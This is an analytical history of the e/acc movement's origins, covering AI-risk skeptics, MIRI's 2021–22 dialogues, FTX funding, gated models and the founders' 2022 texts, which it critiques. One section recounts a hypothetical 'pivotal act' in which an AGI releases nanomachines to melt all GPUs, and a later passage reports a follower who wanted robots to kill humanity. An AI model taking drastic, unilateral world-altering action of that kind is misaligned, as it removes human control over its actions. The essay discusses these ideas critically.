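*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many replies of this sort. The survey is partisan, since it sorts objections by the kind of mistake they supposedly contain, but it is a convenient record of what critics said in these years. The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing in the Guardian in 2014, argued that a catastrophe depends on a long chain of conditions, any of which might fail, so the risk justified caution but not obsession. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing safeguards for a machine nobody understood was like engineering airbags before anyone had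 thought of the car.

The survey also quotes a reply to the Mars comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas laboratories were already spending heavily on more capable AI. On this view, a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that safety methods might take longer to develop than the AI itself, in which case only an early start would help.

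Ng, Winfield and Littman mostly argued about timing and probability. Their arguments didn't require them to believe that building superhuman AI quickly would be good, or that governments should keep out of it. Objections about timing, such as "It is much too early", get weaker with every impressive new system, and by 2022 a person who wanted to oppose AI safety needed a stronger argument.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, came closer to e/acc. It gives a mocking Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines, and in January 2016 it gave one to "alarmists" about AI, among whom it counted Musk and Hawking. ITIF feared that talk of an apocalypse would frighten the public and lead politicians to withhold support from research. e/acc's followers would later make the same complaint about the political effects of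 alarm. But ITIF had been giving the award before AI came up, and the other candidates that year included opponents of genetically modified food, so AI was just one of the technologies it thought people were wrong to fear.

Maciej Cegłowski, who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, had almost the opposite politics. In "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016, he argued that intelligence is not a single quantity one can keep increasing, and that great intelligence does not bring power over the world. As an example, he said Hawking would have had trouble getting a cat into a carrier. He also doubted that a mind could become much more capable just by thinking about itself, since people learn slowly and from contact with others. In the second half of the talk, which was about the believers, he said he thought the idea flattered programmers by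 making them the most important people in history, resembled a religion, and drew attention away from surveillance and the power technology companies already had. Much of this would also apply to e/acc, whose founders give engineers a leading part in the history of the universe.

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Asked about the subject in a live video about a week later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk irresponsible and said that people who argued against AI were arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of the subject. Zuckerberg's argument is the closest from these years to Andreessen's 2023 claim that slowing AI would cause deaths.

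These critics did not form a countermovement, which is an organised movement that opposes the claims of an earlier one. They had no common name, meeting place or programme, and Cegłowski and ITIF probably had little in common besides their criticism of Bostrom. Most of the critics stated their objections and then returned to their usual work.

This is a problem for the theory that loud alarm reliably produces organised opposition. Hawking and Musk reached far more people than any later warning until 2023, but the response was some jokes, a prize and an argument between billionaires. At least two explanations are compatible with the theory. Perhaps people organise only when they have something to lose, and in 2015 no law that would have hurt AI engineers was close to passing. Or the reaction may have been slow. An engineer who read Bostrom with irritation at university in 2015 could well have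 been ready to join a movement by 2022, and bayeslord's recollection of his unease at a later Bostrom paper fits that pattern. I lean towards the first explanation, but the dates are consistent with both.

### "Melt all GPUs" and "Death with Dignity"

In the months before e/acc got its name, the warnings were gloomier and much harder to come across by accident. In September 2021 MIRI opened some chatrooms in which Yudkowsky argued with researchers from other groups, several of whom thought him far too pessimistic. It published the logs almost unedited from November, ending with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) on 2 March 2022. MIRI's index of the logs, "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", describes his outlook as "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want, and that success would now take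 something like a miracle. He also predicted that governments would not handle AI competently. One of the few things he still thought useful was "promoting closure", which meant keeping research private.

One passage became notorious. In the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss what would happen after someone builds AGI. Yudkowsky's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. For somewhere between three months and two years, only a few groups have AGI, and they can choose not to scale it up to a lethal level.
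2. After that, too many groups have it, and one of them destroys the world.
3. The first group must therefore use its own AGI to prevent this, by a "pivotal act" that nobody could manage without such a machine.

As an example, he suggested releasing self-replicating nanomachines to melt all GPUs, the graphics chips that developers use to train AI. He immediately called this a bad choice, since such machines would be needlessly difficult to control in the open air. He used it because it was about as drastic as the act would have to be, and because he could tell anyone who was outraged, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." But he added that what he did have in mind was also outside the range of politically acceptable ideas.

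Richard Ngo was not persuaded. He thought people might build systems that understood the world very well without pursuing goals of their own, and that these could help solve alignment before anything more dangerous existed. The whole log shows that AI safety researchers disagreed about the basics, but someone who had seen only the three words about GPUs would have concluded that they wanted to destroy everyone's computers, or to have a single laboratory impose its will on the planet. The objection to a single laboratory having that power is fair even in context.

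The logs were long and technical, but they spread. MIRI mirrored them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* retold the argument, including the passage about the pivotal act, for a popular newsletter's readers. The audience was still small compared with Hawking's, but it overlapped with the part of Twitter where e/acc began. That overlap matters more than the audience's size in explaining a movement of a few friends.

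On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but most of the post was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%. He chose this measure to give people a reason to keep working when their efforts could hardly change the probability.

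In the post, Yudkowsky advised readers against running through the streets wailing, partly because it would lead the public to associate a true belief with people who could not control themselves. He also told them not to lie about how bad things were, and warned against desperate schemes. Others in the community worried about the post's effect on morale. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that the odds are terrible but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing".

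An outsider could find the post worse than that. The founders of e/acc wanted engineers to feel like heroes, and the best-known figure in AI safety was telling the people who agreed with him that they had probably already lost. But Jezos and his friends had been talking since early in the pandemic, so neither the dialogues nor this post can have brought them together. At most, they got better material for a conversation they were already having.

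### Money from FTX

In early 2022 effective altruists appeared to have a great deal of money, which made their pessimism about AI harder to ignore. In late February the philanthropic foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, opened a fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and said that it could in principle manage $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

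The FTX Future Fund also planned to give money away quickly. According to its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), 21 part-time grantmakers would each receive a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend at their own discretion within about six months. That April, Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff with safety as its stated purpose, announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried.

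To people who already disliked effective altruism, this made it a different kind of threat, because people who thought AI might kill everyone could now pay for careers, institutes and even a competitor to OpenAI. Yet pro-technology circles did not treat the fund as an enemy. Its announcement appeared on Marginal Revolution, the blog of Tyler Cowen, who had helped start progress studies. Cowen's readers shared many of the fund's interests, such as better institutions.

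*Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead, 2022) gave the first public account of the grants on 30 June, a month after e/acc got its name. Until then, outsiders knew mainly what the fund had promised. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the total at around $100 million by the time FTX collapsed that November. This is the lower of the two figures in the announcement, and not all of the money was for AI.

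### Models behind a waiting list

Engineers who didn't read LessWrong or philanthropic announcements could still run into AI caution when they tried to use a model. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually coherent text, but declined to release the full version. It said it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers complained at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

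OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Developers would have needed these numbers to run the model independently. Customers used it through OpenAI's servers from 2020, at first after joining a waiting list. In April 2022 the company showed DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and again gave only a limited number of people access. In May, about a week before the first e/acc tweets, Google presented a rival, Imagen, and offered no public access.

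With the image generators, the companies were mostly concerned about sexual and violent pictures, faked photographs of real people, and social biases learned from the training data. These are concerns of AI ethics rather than AI safety, and they have little to do with extinction. The companies also had a commercial motive, because a company that keeps the weights can charge for every use.

Outsiders, though, could not easily see the distinction. A programmer on the waiting list knew that a handful of companies had decided who could be trusted with a new tool and had given safety as the reason. If he had also read that Yudkowsky recommended "closure", he could reasonably conclude that the pessimists were getting their way, even if the companies had other concerns in mind. Gating is therefore a plausible source of resentment even without public alarm. It also affected engineers directly, unlike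 Hawking's interview.

Objecting to closed models did not have to lead to accelerationism. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in 2020, responded to GPT-3 by building and releasing its own open models, and some of its leading members took the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously.

### After the founding tweets

Yudkowsky's most quoted written warning from this period, *AGI Ruin*, came too late to have provoked e/acc. This long list of reasons to expect disaster appeared in June 2022, days after zestular had supplied the movement's name. In it he says his standards had fallen so low that he would accept a powerful AGI that did something useful with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Jezos and bayeslord published their principles on 10 July, so the list could have influenced what they wrote there about "AGI alarmists", but not the decision to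 start e/acc.

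## What the founders of e/acc wrote in 2022 and whom they opposed

Jezos and bayeslord published their principles on 10 July 2022, when e/acc was not quite six weeks old and already had a founding text by someone else. These two texts and a few tweets are the best evidence of what the founders wanted, because they date from before e/acc had an audience to impress. AI safety was among the founders' targets from the first day, but they wrote more about physics, markets and the future of consciousness. They attacked people who worried about AI more for wanting to control it than for thinking it dangerous.

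### Four accounts and two texts

In the tweet that announced a new philosophy, creatine_cycle tagged three other accounts: zestular, BasedBeff and bayeslord. Later sources name only some of the four. Know Your Meme credits creatine_cycle, zestular and BasedBeff, but not bayeslord. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Fridman introduces Beff Jezos as the movement's creator. Verdon calls bayeslord his co-founder and says the two of them wrote the manifesto, but neither he nor Fridman mentions creatine_cycle or zestular.

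The account names are also confusing. The user zestular published the first newsletter under the display name "swarthy". Know Your Meme at one point spells the handle "zetular", and Jezos calls him "Zesty". Jezos himself posted as BasedBeff in the spring of 2022 and later as BasedBeffJezos, while Studio Dirt calls him BeffJezos.

In their July notes, Jezos and bayeslord send readers to "the original post by Swarthy", which shows that swarthy wrote first. By March 2023 he had gone quiet. In the diyhpl.us transcript, someone says that he is "lost to the wind", and bayeslord explains that he is taking a break from Twitter. Swarthy had named e/acc and first defined it, but Jezos and bayeslord were the ones who went on explaining it to the public, so people who know the movement only from their interviews will wrongly think it began with thermodynamics.

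That emphasis came from Verdon. He started out in theoretical physics, studying black holes, and took a doctorate in quantum machine learning. He worked on quantum computers at Google before moving to X, the secretive research arm of Google's parent company. Bayeslord was still anonymous at the time of the Fridman interview.

### Swarthy's theses

The post of 31 May is a numbered list of theses with tweets and quotations between them. One quotation, about capitalism becoming aware of itself, comes from a 2017 essay by Nick Land. Know Your Meme's screenshots show eight of the theses, which are numbered up to ten.

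Humanity's overriding goal, swarthy wrote, is to preserve "the light of consciousness", a phrase from a 2018 tweet in which Elon Musk argued for settling other planets. He argues that technology and markets, which he together calls "technocapital", are growing more powerful, that nobody can stop them, and that their growth unsettles societies and breeds "mind viruses". In his view, whoever first controls AI and technocapital will have immense influence over the future of consciousness. The tenth thesis defines e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for making the technocapital singularity as likely as possible, so that new forms of consciousness can flourish afterwards.

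In the sixth thesis, swarthy warns that better technology makes it easier to wipe out every conscious being in this part of the universe. This is gloomier than e/acc's later reputation would suggest. Yudkowsky or Bostrom could have written that thesis and the one about whoever controls AI first. Swarthy differs from them in concluding that trying to stall progress is risky too. He doesn't say which risk is larger.

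One of the tweets he embedded, which bayeslord had posted on 30 May, the day before e/acc got its name, is similar in tone. Bayeslord admits to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this" and says he understands why other people are. But he thinks the train isn't slowing down, that nobody can redesign the economy to avoid what is coming, and that "You cannot melt the GPUs." The last remark echoes the example Yudkowsky had used in the dialogues MIRI published six months earlier, and is the clearest sign in the founding text that the group was following arguments inside AI safety.

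The rebuttal is also odd because bayeslord argues only that the proposed remedy is impossible, not that AI is safe. He says instead that "every problem must be solved online". He probably meant "online" in the engineers' sense of correcting a system while it is running, since Jezos used the word that way in March 2023 when he called for a culture that is "online and adaptive". Yudkowsky thought people could not do this with a superhuman AI, because the first serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether people would get a second try, but swarthy and bayeslord didn't address that question in the post.

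Two of Swarthy's theses are hard to reconcile. Swarthy says in the third that nobody can stop technocapital, but in the ninth, in capital letters, that humans have agency and can affect how the turning point arrives. The third thesis is too strong if people can affect the turning point, since some of them might delay it, but a movement has nothing to do if they can't.

In another embedded tweet, Jezos wrote that "at least in our conversation, we focused on post-humanist angles". He also described a "fractal optimization algorithm" that created life, intelligence and every larger organism, and that e/acc aims to extend. The tweet got only three likes, but it is valuable because he posted it on 31 May 2022, when the conversation was fresh in his mind, and said the conversation was mainly about the future beyond humanity. His better-known recollection, that the group bonded over mocking EAs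 and AI safety, came nine months later.

According to Know Your Meme, swarthy also defended e/acc against the misconceptions that it was the same as effective altruism (EA) or right accelerationism. The first misconception is surprising because e/acc later defined itself against EA. Perhaps he thought the parody in the name was too subtle, or perhaps the two movements sounded alike to people on that part of Twitter, since both talked about the long-term future of intelligence.

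### The gatekeepers

The next day, 1 June, Jezos tweeted a much angrier definition. E/acc, he wrote, is what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who try to make themselves the gatekeepers of AI and control its power. He ended, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

Jezos did not say who the technocrats were. He could have meant AI safety researchers, some of whom wanted one careful laboratory to reach AGI first. He could equally have meant OpenAI and Google, which restricted their image generators, or officials who wanted to regulate the industry. An engineer who resented any of these groups could agree with the tweet. In each case the complaint is about power, and Jezos does not address whether the beast might hurt someone.

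Followers soon began to make jokes of their own, which show what they thought e/acc included. On 19 June a user called Andr3jH posted a design for an e/acc flag with four small stars, which stood for technology, the market, "poasting" (Twitter slang for posting) and alignment, the central problem of AI safety. The design was a joke, but 211 people liked it.

### From heat to capitalism

The July text is a list of short points that Jezos and bayeslord say they compiled quickly after public and private conversations. It contains the argument that made e/acc distinctive, which starts with molecules and ends with space colonisation.

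The founders begin with "dissipative adaptation", a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England about matter that an outside source of energy keeps pushing, as sunlight pushes the chemicals in a pond. Such matter sometimes absorbs enough energy to change its shape, and if it then gives the energy off as heat, it has trouble changing back. Over many such changes it can drift into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that source. England suggested that this might help explain how lifelike behaviour began, but the founders state the idea as a fact. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this account, life replicates because living things are good at this and more copies of them are better still, and evolution is a special case of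 the same principle.

The founders next treat intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. Useful designs evolve over many generations, but an intelligent creature can notice a pattern and exploit it the same day. The founders also suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence becomes large and layered enough.

They then apply the idea to groups. They call a company or a state a "meta-organism", a whole made up of many agents. Companies in a market compete for resources, which tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation, a still larger organism. The founders call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because, in their view, it detects what is useful and directs energy towards it, as a brain does for a body. In a note, they credit Land with the same idea.

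The political part of the argument depends on variance, meaning how much the members of a population differ. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in its simple form relates how fast average fitness rises to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the members of an asexual population leave 1.0 offspring each on average and the other half leave 1.2. The average starts at 1.1 and rises to about 1.109 in the next generation, because the offspring of the more successful half make up more of the population. If the two halves leave 0.9 and 1.3 instead, the gap between them doubles and the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.136, four times the increase.

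The founders infer that a civilisation should let people try as many different things as possible, and that central control does damage because planners suppress variety in order to make society easier to manage. They also give reasons why planners will fail even on their own terms:

- Societies are chaotic, and the people at the top receive only part of the information about them.
- Total surveillance would not solve this, because planners would still have to squeeze a very complex system into a model simple enough for humans to understand.
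- Information decays on its way up a hierarchy.
- If the people at the top become corrupt, the whole system goes wrong with them.

When a new technology appears, they conclude, letting the free market find uses for it is much better than "fear-mongering".

The founders end by calling e/acc an attempt to follow the "will of the universe" by embracing what they believe is a physical bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. They claim no particular loyalty to biological life. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist, and the founders say intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars.

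### Where the argument fails

The smallest fault is in the physics, where the founders derive dissipative adaptation from a theorem that doesn't exist, the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". The name combines those of three related results. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem relates how a system near equilibrium responds to a small push to how it fluctuates when left alone. The Jarzynski equality and the Crooks fluctuation theorem also hold for systems driven far from equilibrium. Verdon has the training to know the difference, so the mistake more likely came from haste than ignorance.

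The Crooks theorem is the closest of the three to what the founders need, and it does not support the conclusion they draw. Suppose an experimenter pulls on a molecule in warm water and records the work *W* that each pull takes. She then runs the same procedure in reverse. The probabilities are related by

*P*(forward, *W*) / *P*(reverse, −*W*) = exp[(*W* − Δ*F*) / *kT*]

where Δ*F* is the change in the molecule's free energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the water. The difference *W* − Δ*F* is the work she has wasted as heat. If she wastes 10 *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

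The exponential relationship is real, but it compares a process with its reversal, and the founders wanted to compare two different futures. Heat alone is not enough for that, because how likely a system is to reach a state also depends on the state's energy and on how easily the system can get there. A dry log would give off a lot of heat if it burned, but it can lie in a fireplace for a century if nothing lights it.

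Even if the universe did favour whatever gives off the most heat, that would be a poor guide to economic policy. A nuclear war would release a great deal of energy very quickly. A machine civilisation that had exterminated its makers and surrounded the sun with solar panels would also release a great deal, and for much longer. The founders' principle contains no preference for human beings, and at least one follower reportedly accepted the consequence. In October 2022 a Twitter user named Daniel wrote that an e/acc supporter at a meetup had told him the point was to let the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. Daniel was trying to be funny, and this is one man's account of one conversation. But the view he described is a fair reading of the July notes, in which the founders compare loyalty to the human form to the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

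A reader raised a more general objection in a comment under the notes, which is that nature's tendencies don't determine what people should do. He imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that the disease should consume her and return her nutrients to the soil. The example is well chosen because a tumour is very good at capturing energy and replicating, and nobody thinks this is a reason to leave it untreated.

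Fridman put a milder version of this worry to Verdon, who answered that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. But the fact that gravity makes things fall doesn't mean that people should jump, and engineers who understand it put railings on staircases. Verdon also said that the law is only statistical, so civilisation is "not on stiff rails". Elsewhere in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says a movement is worth having because beliefs about the future help to bring it about. That is a sensible reason to spread optimism, but it means that human choices settle the outcome, so the founders need some other argument that growth is the right choice. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, published on Mike Masnick's site Techdirt, objects to the appeal to inevitability on political grounds, as a way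 of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative.

The founders also need to explain where their opponents come from. In *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a discussion on LessWrong, one critic complains that e/acc treats markets as the natural order and effective altruists and regulators as unnatural interference, although everything is part of nature. The July notes strengthen this objection, since they list states among the meta-organisms and describe hierarchies as part of civilisation's intelligence. A government that restricts AI would then be one more organism adapting to its environment. The same critic calls Verdon's mixture of machine learning, thermodynamics and economics the most substantial thing he ever found in e/acc writing, and thinks it was too deep for most followers.

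Verdon's later defence of energy as a yardstick is not convincing either. He told Fridman that EA counts pleasure and suffering, which people can distort, whereas physical energy is an objective quantity with few ways to game it. But it is easy to game, since a country could double its score by heating the sea. The measurement would be objective, but choosing to care about it would still be a value judgement, and physics doesn't justify that choice any more than it justifies relieving suffering.

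Fisher's theorem has a limit that matters more for AI. Variance speeds up improvement because the less successful members of a population leave fewer descendants, so the method depends on failures that stay local. If one bad variant can destroy the entire population, greater variance makes that outcome more likely. Jezos came close to this point in March 2023, when he conceded that variance has "more potential for downside, sure", but he moved on at once to the upside. He said that the American states had tried different Covid policies and found the best balance faster than China, which had relied on a single one. He gave no figures, and even if the comparison is right, the failures in it were local, since some states could make mistakes and others survive to learn from them.

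None of the July points contains an argument that a very capable AI would obey people or leave them alive. Verdon offered one in December 2023, when he told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable systems and the market will select safe ones, much as people turned wolves into dogs. This may well be right about ordinary products, but like Thierer's case against prior restraint, it assumes that people can recover from a mistake. Verdon dismisses the concern that they might not, because he thinks the future is too chaotic for anyone to put a probability on doom. But in the same interview he says that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically", and if chaos rules out the pessimists' forecast, it should also cast doubt on his.

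The case against central planning still holds, because it doesn't depend on the physics. Planners do lack information, and some of it does get lost in hierarchies. Max More made much the same argument in the 1990s, drawing on Hayek rather than thermodynamics. The thermodynamics lets the founders present a preference for free markets as a fact about the universe.

### How much of it was about AI safety

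The July notes contain 36 points, not counting the introduction and one line that serves as a heading. The counts by subject below are approximate, and the exact numbers depend on where one point ends and the next begins.

| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Physics, evolution and intelligence | 6 |
| Companies, markets and central control | 16 |
| Faith in the process and the "will of the universe" | 2 |
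| Life beyond biology | 4 |
| Replies to AI safety and to people who want to slow down | 8 |

So about a fifth of the text is a reply to AI safety, and that is a generous count. One of the eight points contrasts e/acc with "anti-AGI factions of EA" because those factions favour regulation. The other seven follow a promise of counter-arguments to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". Four of those seven are complaints about people who think the human form is special, and a reader could just as well count them under life beyond biology. Without those four, the share falls to one point in nine. In another of the seven, the founders tell readers not to worry about "zombie" machines, which would be intelligent but not conscious, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. The founders give no evidence for this.

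The proportion is similar in swarthy's post. Of the eight theses in the screenshots, one accompanies the tweet about GPUs and another is a warning against stalling progress. The other six concern consciousness, technocapital and who will control them. The 1 June tweet is entirely about AI, but whether it is about AI safety depends on whom Jezos meant.

The founders oppose three groups in these texts. The largest is people who run things from the top: technocrats, regulators, would-be gatekeepers, and the Chinese Communist Party, whose surveillance the founders mention as an extreme case. The second is people who want to slow or stop AI, including the "anti-AGI factions of EA". That phrase is more careful than the later insults, since it implies that other parts of EA are acceptable. The third is people who put humanity at the centre, including transhumanists. The July notes name no individual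 opponent and no laboratory.

The founders accuse nearly all of these groups of wanting to hold a complex process still. They treat AI safety as one example among several of a mistake that governments and planners also make. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" for the age of AI. That fits the largest group of the founders' points quite well, but not their post-humanism, which most believers in free markets would find alarming.

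Counting points can also mislead. In March 2023 bayeslord said that the founders had been too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" and had just put out their principles for people who would understand. He added that being hard to pin down had protected them from attack. If so, the group may have argued about AI safety much more than it wrote about it. A count also leaves out the group's name, which would make no sense without effective altruism.

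### What the founders said later

Most of the founders' explanations of why they started e/acc date from 2023 or later, when they had an audience and were in a public dispute. These explanations are worth considering, but a motive is much more credible if there is some trace of it in the 2022 texts.

Hostility to AI safety passes that test. In March 2023 Jezos coupled it with a dislike of the "hallmonitor complex", his name for people who try to control others' lives. He also said that EA was popular and that the founders had "decided to troll them a bit". The GPU tweet, the parody in the name and the broader complaint about controllers support him on both points.

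The story about Bostrom's paper has some support as well. In the same conversation bayeslord said that he and Jezos had discussed it "back last January", when Covid had made such a system of control seem more realistic and Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to be gaining power. He probably meant January 2022, because Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November. He called the surveillance he found in the paper a "panopticon", a prison in which the guards can see everyone. Jezos and bayeslord used the same word in their notes in July 2022, but they applied it to China and didn't mention Bostrom.

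If these memories are accurate, bayeslord took the paper seriously and was apprehensive about AI himself, but what frightened him was the proposed remedy, worldwide surveillance. A warning with a milder remedy might have bothered him less. This is only a guess, since he recalled the episode after a year of arguing with the people who had made the warnings.

There is less evidence for the workplace explanation. Jezos said in March 2023 that e/acc began as a revolt by talented engineers whom bureaucracy had crushed, and Asparouhova makes this central to her account in The New Atlantis. She quotes his tweet that large technology firms select for "pure status-seekers rather than builders". The tweet of 1 June 2022 was written on behalf of engineers, but they were fed up with people who want to control AI, not with their managers. The July passage about information decaying as it moves up a hierarchy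 may partly reflect experience of working in a big company.

Asparouhova calls e/acc an antidote to the embarrassment left by the techlash, but the tweets and texts of May to July 2022 don't mention that embarrassment. It could still explain why e/acc later appealed to so many people, though not necessarily why the people behind four accounts came up with it.

Verdon gave his fullest account to Fridman. He said he opened an anonymous account towards the end of his time at Alphabet to relieve the pressure of answering for everything he posted under his own name. He found that limits on what he could say had also been limiting what he could think. Then, in late 2021 and early 2022, he noticed "a lot of pessimism about the future in general and pessimism about tech", which social media was amplifying. He believed that pessimism tends to be self-fulfilling, so he felt some responsibility to engineer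 a movement of "viral optimism" against it.

He does not mention AI doom here, although MIRI was publishing its bleakest dialogues in the months he names. Earlier, in March 2023, he said that clever friends were "completely doomerpilled because they read too much lesswrong or yud" (Yudkowsky), and that he had heard of suicides. Both accounts may be true, and AI doom may have been the part of the general gloom he saw most closely. If he did see friends in that state, he was reacting to harm from warnings that circulated inside a small community long before the open letters.

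Verdon told Fridman that he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. He objected that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because someone can always demand a little more certainty, and more surveillance to get it. He said that EA had begun as a healthy community for engineers and intellectuals and had gone wrong when it acquired money, organisations and seats on OpenAI's board. That account closely matches the tweet of 1 June 2022. But he was speaking within weeks of the OpenAI crisis, and days after journalists had revealed his identity against his will, so abuse of power was understandably on his mind.

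Jezos gives a still later account in Manifold's 2026 podcast interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He says that when he came to the Bay Area "every AI lab was a doomer lab" and he thought people needed an ideological counterbalance. That cannot be why he founded e/acc, because he puts his arrival a little over three years before the interview, in late 2022 or early 2023, when e/acc had already existed for months. His account shows how easily a founder can revise a movement's origins to suit a current dispute, though what he saw at the labs may explain why he kept going.

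Most of these accounts leave out a possible commercial motive. Verdon told Fridman that he wrote the manifesto around the time he founded Extropic, which designs computers for AI using the same branch of physics as the July notes. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, the company has raised about $14 million. His alter ego has linked the business to the philosophy, describing the company's work as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Limits on AI development would be bad for a company that sells AI hardware. There is no evidence that this is why he wrote the notes, and he had been talking about the ideas before he had anything to sell. In March 2023, though, he said that effective altruists were looking for sensitive points in the supply chain where they could control AI, and that he wanted to build on completely different materials so that a ban on GPUs would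 not stop him.

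## How e/acc grew between ChatGPT and the end of 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, e/acc was six months old and its popular jokes got about 200 likes. A year later, Baker-White (2023) unmasked Verdon in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* and wrote that Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up school Y Combinator and "several dozen other Silicon Valley luminaries" had begun aligning with the movement. The pause letter did not start e/acc's growth, which was already under way. It is harder to say whether the warnings of 2023 sped it up, because the surviving numbers are poor for the months that matter most. The alarm's clearest effect was on Andreessen, who publicly explained why he had written against it.

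### Likes, followers and profiles

The earliest numbers come from Know Your Meme, which reproduces posts about e/acc along with their likes.

| Date | Account | Subject | Likes | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2022 | Andr3jH | A flag for e/acc | 211 | not public |
| 16 October 2022 | bryancsk | A shortage of the stimulant Adderall as a blow to e/acc | 176 | not public |
| 17 October 2022 | growing_daniel | A follower who wanted the robots to win | 214 | not public |
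| 30 January 2023 | knowclarified | Mockery of people who want to cut energy use | 1,109 | 417,400 |
| 8 March 2023 | Grimes | A plea for "aligned acceleration" | 4,206 | 763,300 |
| 10 March 2023 | colossusofdoubt | An engineer who believes whatever he read last | 1,190 | 178,500 |

Likes on e/acc posts did not rise between June and October 2022. By the end of January 2023 they were about five times as high. Grimes got nearly four times the January number three weeks before newspapers reported the pause letter.

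Editors picked these posts, so they are not a random sample. Grimes is a famous musician whose posts attract attention whatever they are about, and this one was at most a weak endorsement, since she also asked for a thousandfold boost to alignment research. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, between the two groups of posts, and changed how the site worked. Twitter began showing view counts publicly only that December, so nobody can tell whether the earlier jokes reached fewer people or amused fewer of those who saw them.

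One likely source of error, however, would understate the growth. Know Your Meme describes the June post's likes as ten months' worth and the October posts' as six months' worth, which dates the count to about April 2023. The older posts had much longer to collect likes and still had far fewer. I think the growth was real, but the table isn't a reliable measure of its size. It also can't show whether growth sped up after the pause letter, because its latest post is from 10 March.

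Search data would have a different weakness. Google Trends scales search interest so that the peak in the chosen period is 100. If that period includes the press coverage of late 2023, searches by a few thousand people that spring will barely show.

When Forbes unmasked Beff Jezos on 1 December 2023, it reported that his account had 50,000 followers. Days later, Santiago Cortés put the number at 67,100 in *E/acc rising*. That would be a rise of about a third, though 50,000 is a round number and may have been out of date when Forbes printed it. Neither figure shows how the alarm affected follower numbers, which would require counts from March and June.

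Putting the label in a Twitter profile is better evidence of commitment than liking a post, because everyone who visits the profile can see it. Business Insider ran an article about these profiles in July 2023. On 7 September The Irish Times (2023) called e/acc the "latest obscure philosophy" and reported that it had begun "popping up in user profiles", including Andreessen's and Tan's. In December Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor, told Santiago Cortés in an interview that he had noticed more and more such profiles a few months earlier. The newsletter Ben's Bites also dates the arrival of the big names to summer 2023.

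The first signs that e/acc was growing came before the warnings of spring 2023, but the first signs of prominent support came after them. Part of that gap may reflect when journalists noticed, since newspapers are usually slow to report on jokes. Bayeslord was already calling the label viral on 3 March.

### Several causes at once

Six events could have enlarged e/acc in this period, and each would have left a somewhat different trace.

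| Possible driver | Date | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in venture funding | During 2022 | Growth in 2022, mostly among founders and investors | Likes flat until October; many later adopters were founders or investors |
| Collapse of FTX | November 2022 | Growth from mid-November, with jokes about EA's disgrace | Growth by January; the surviving jokes are about other things |
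| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Growth from December, with jokes about AI models | Good fit |
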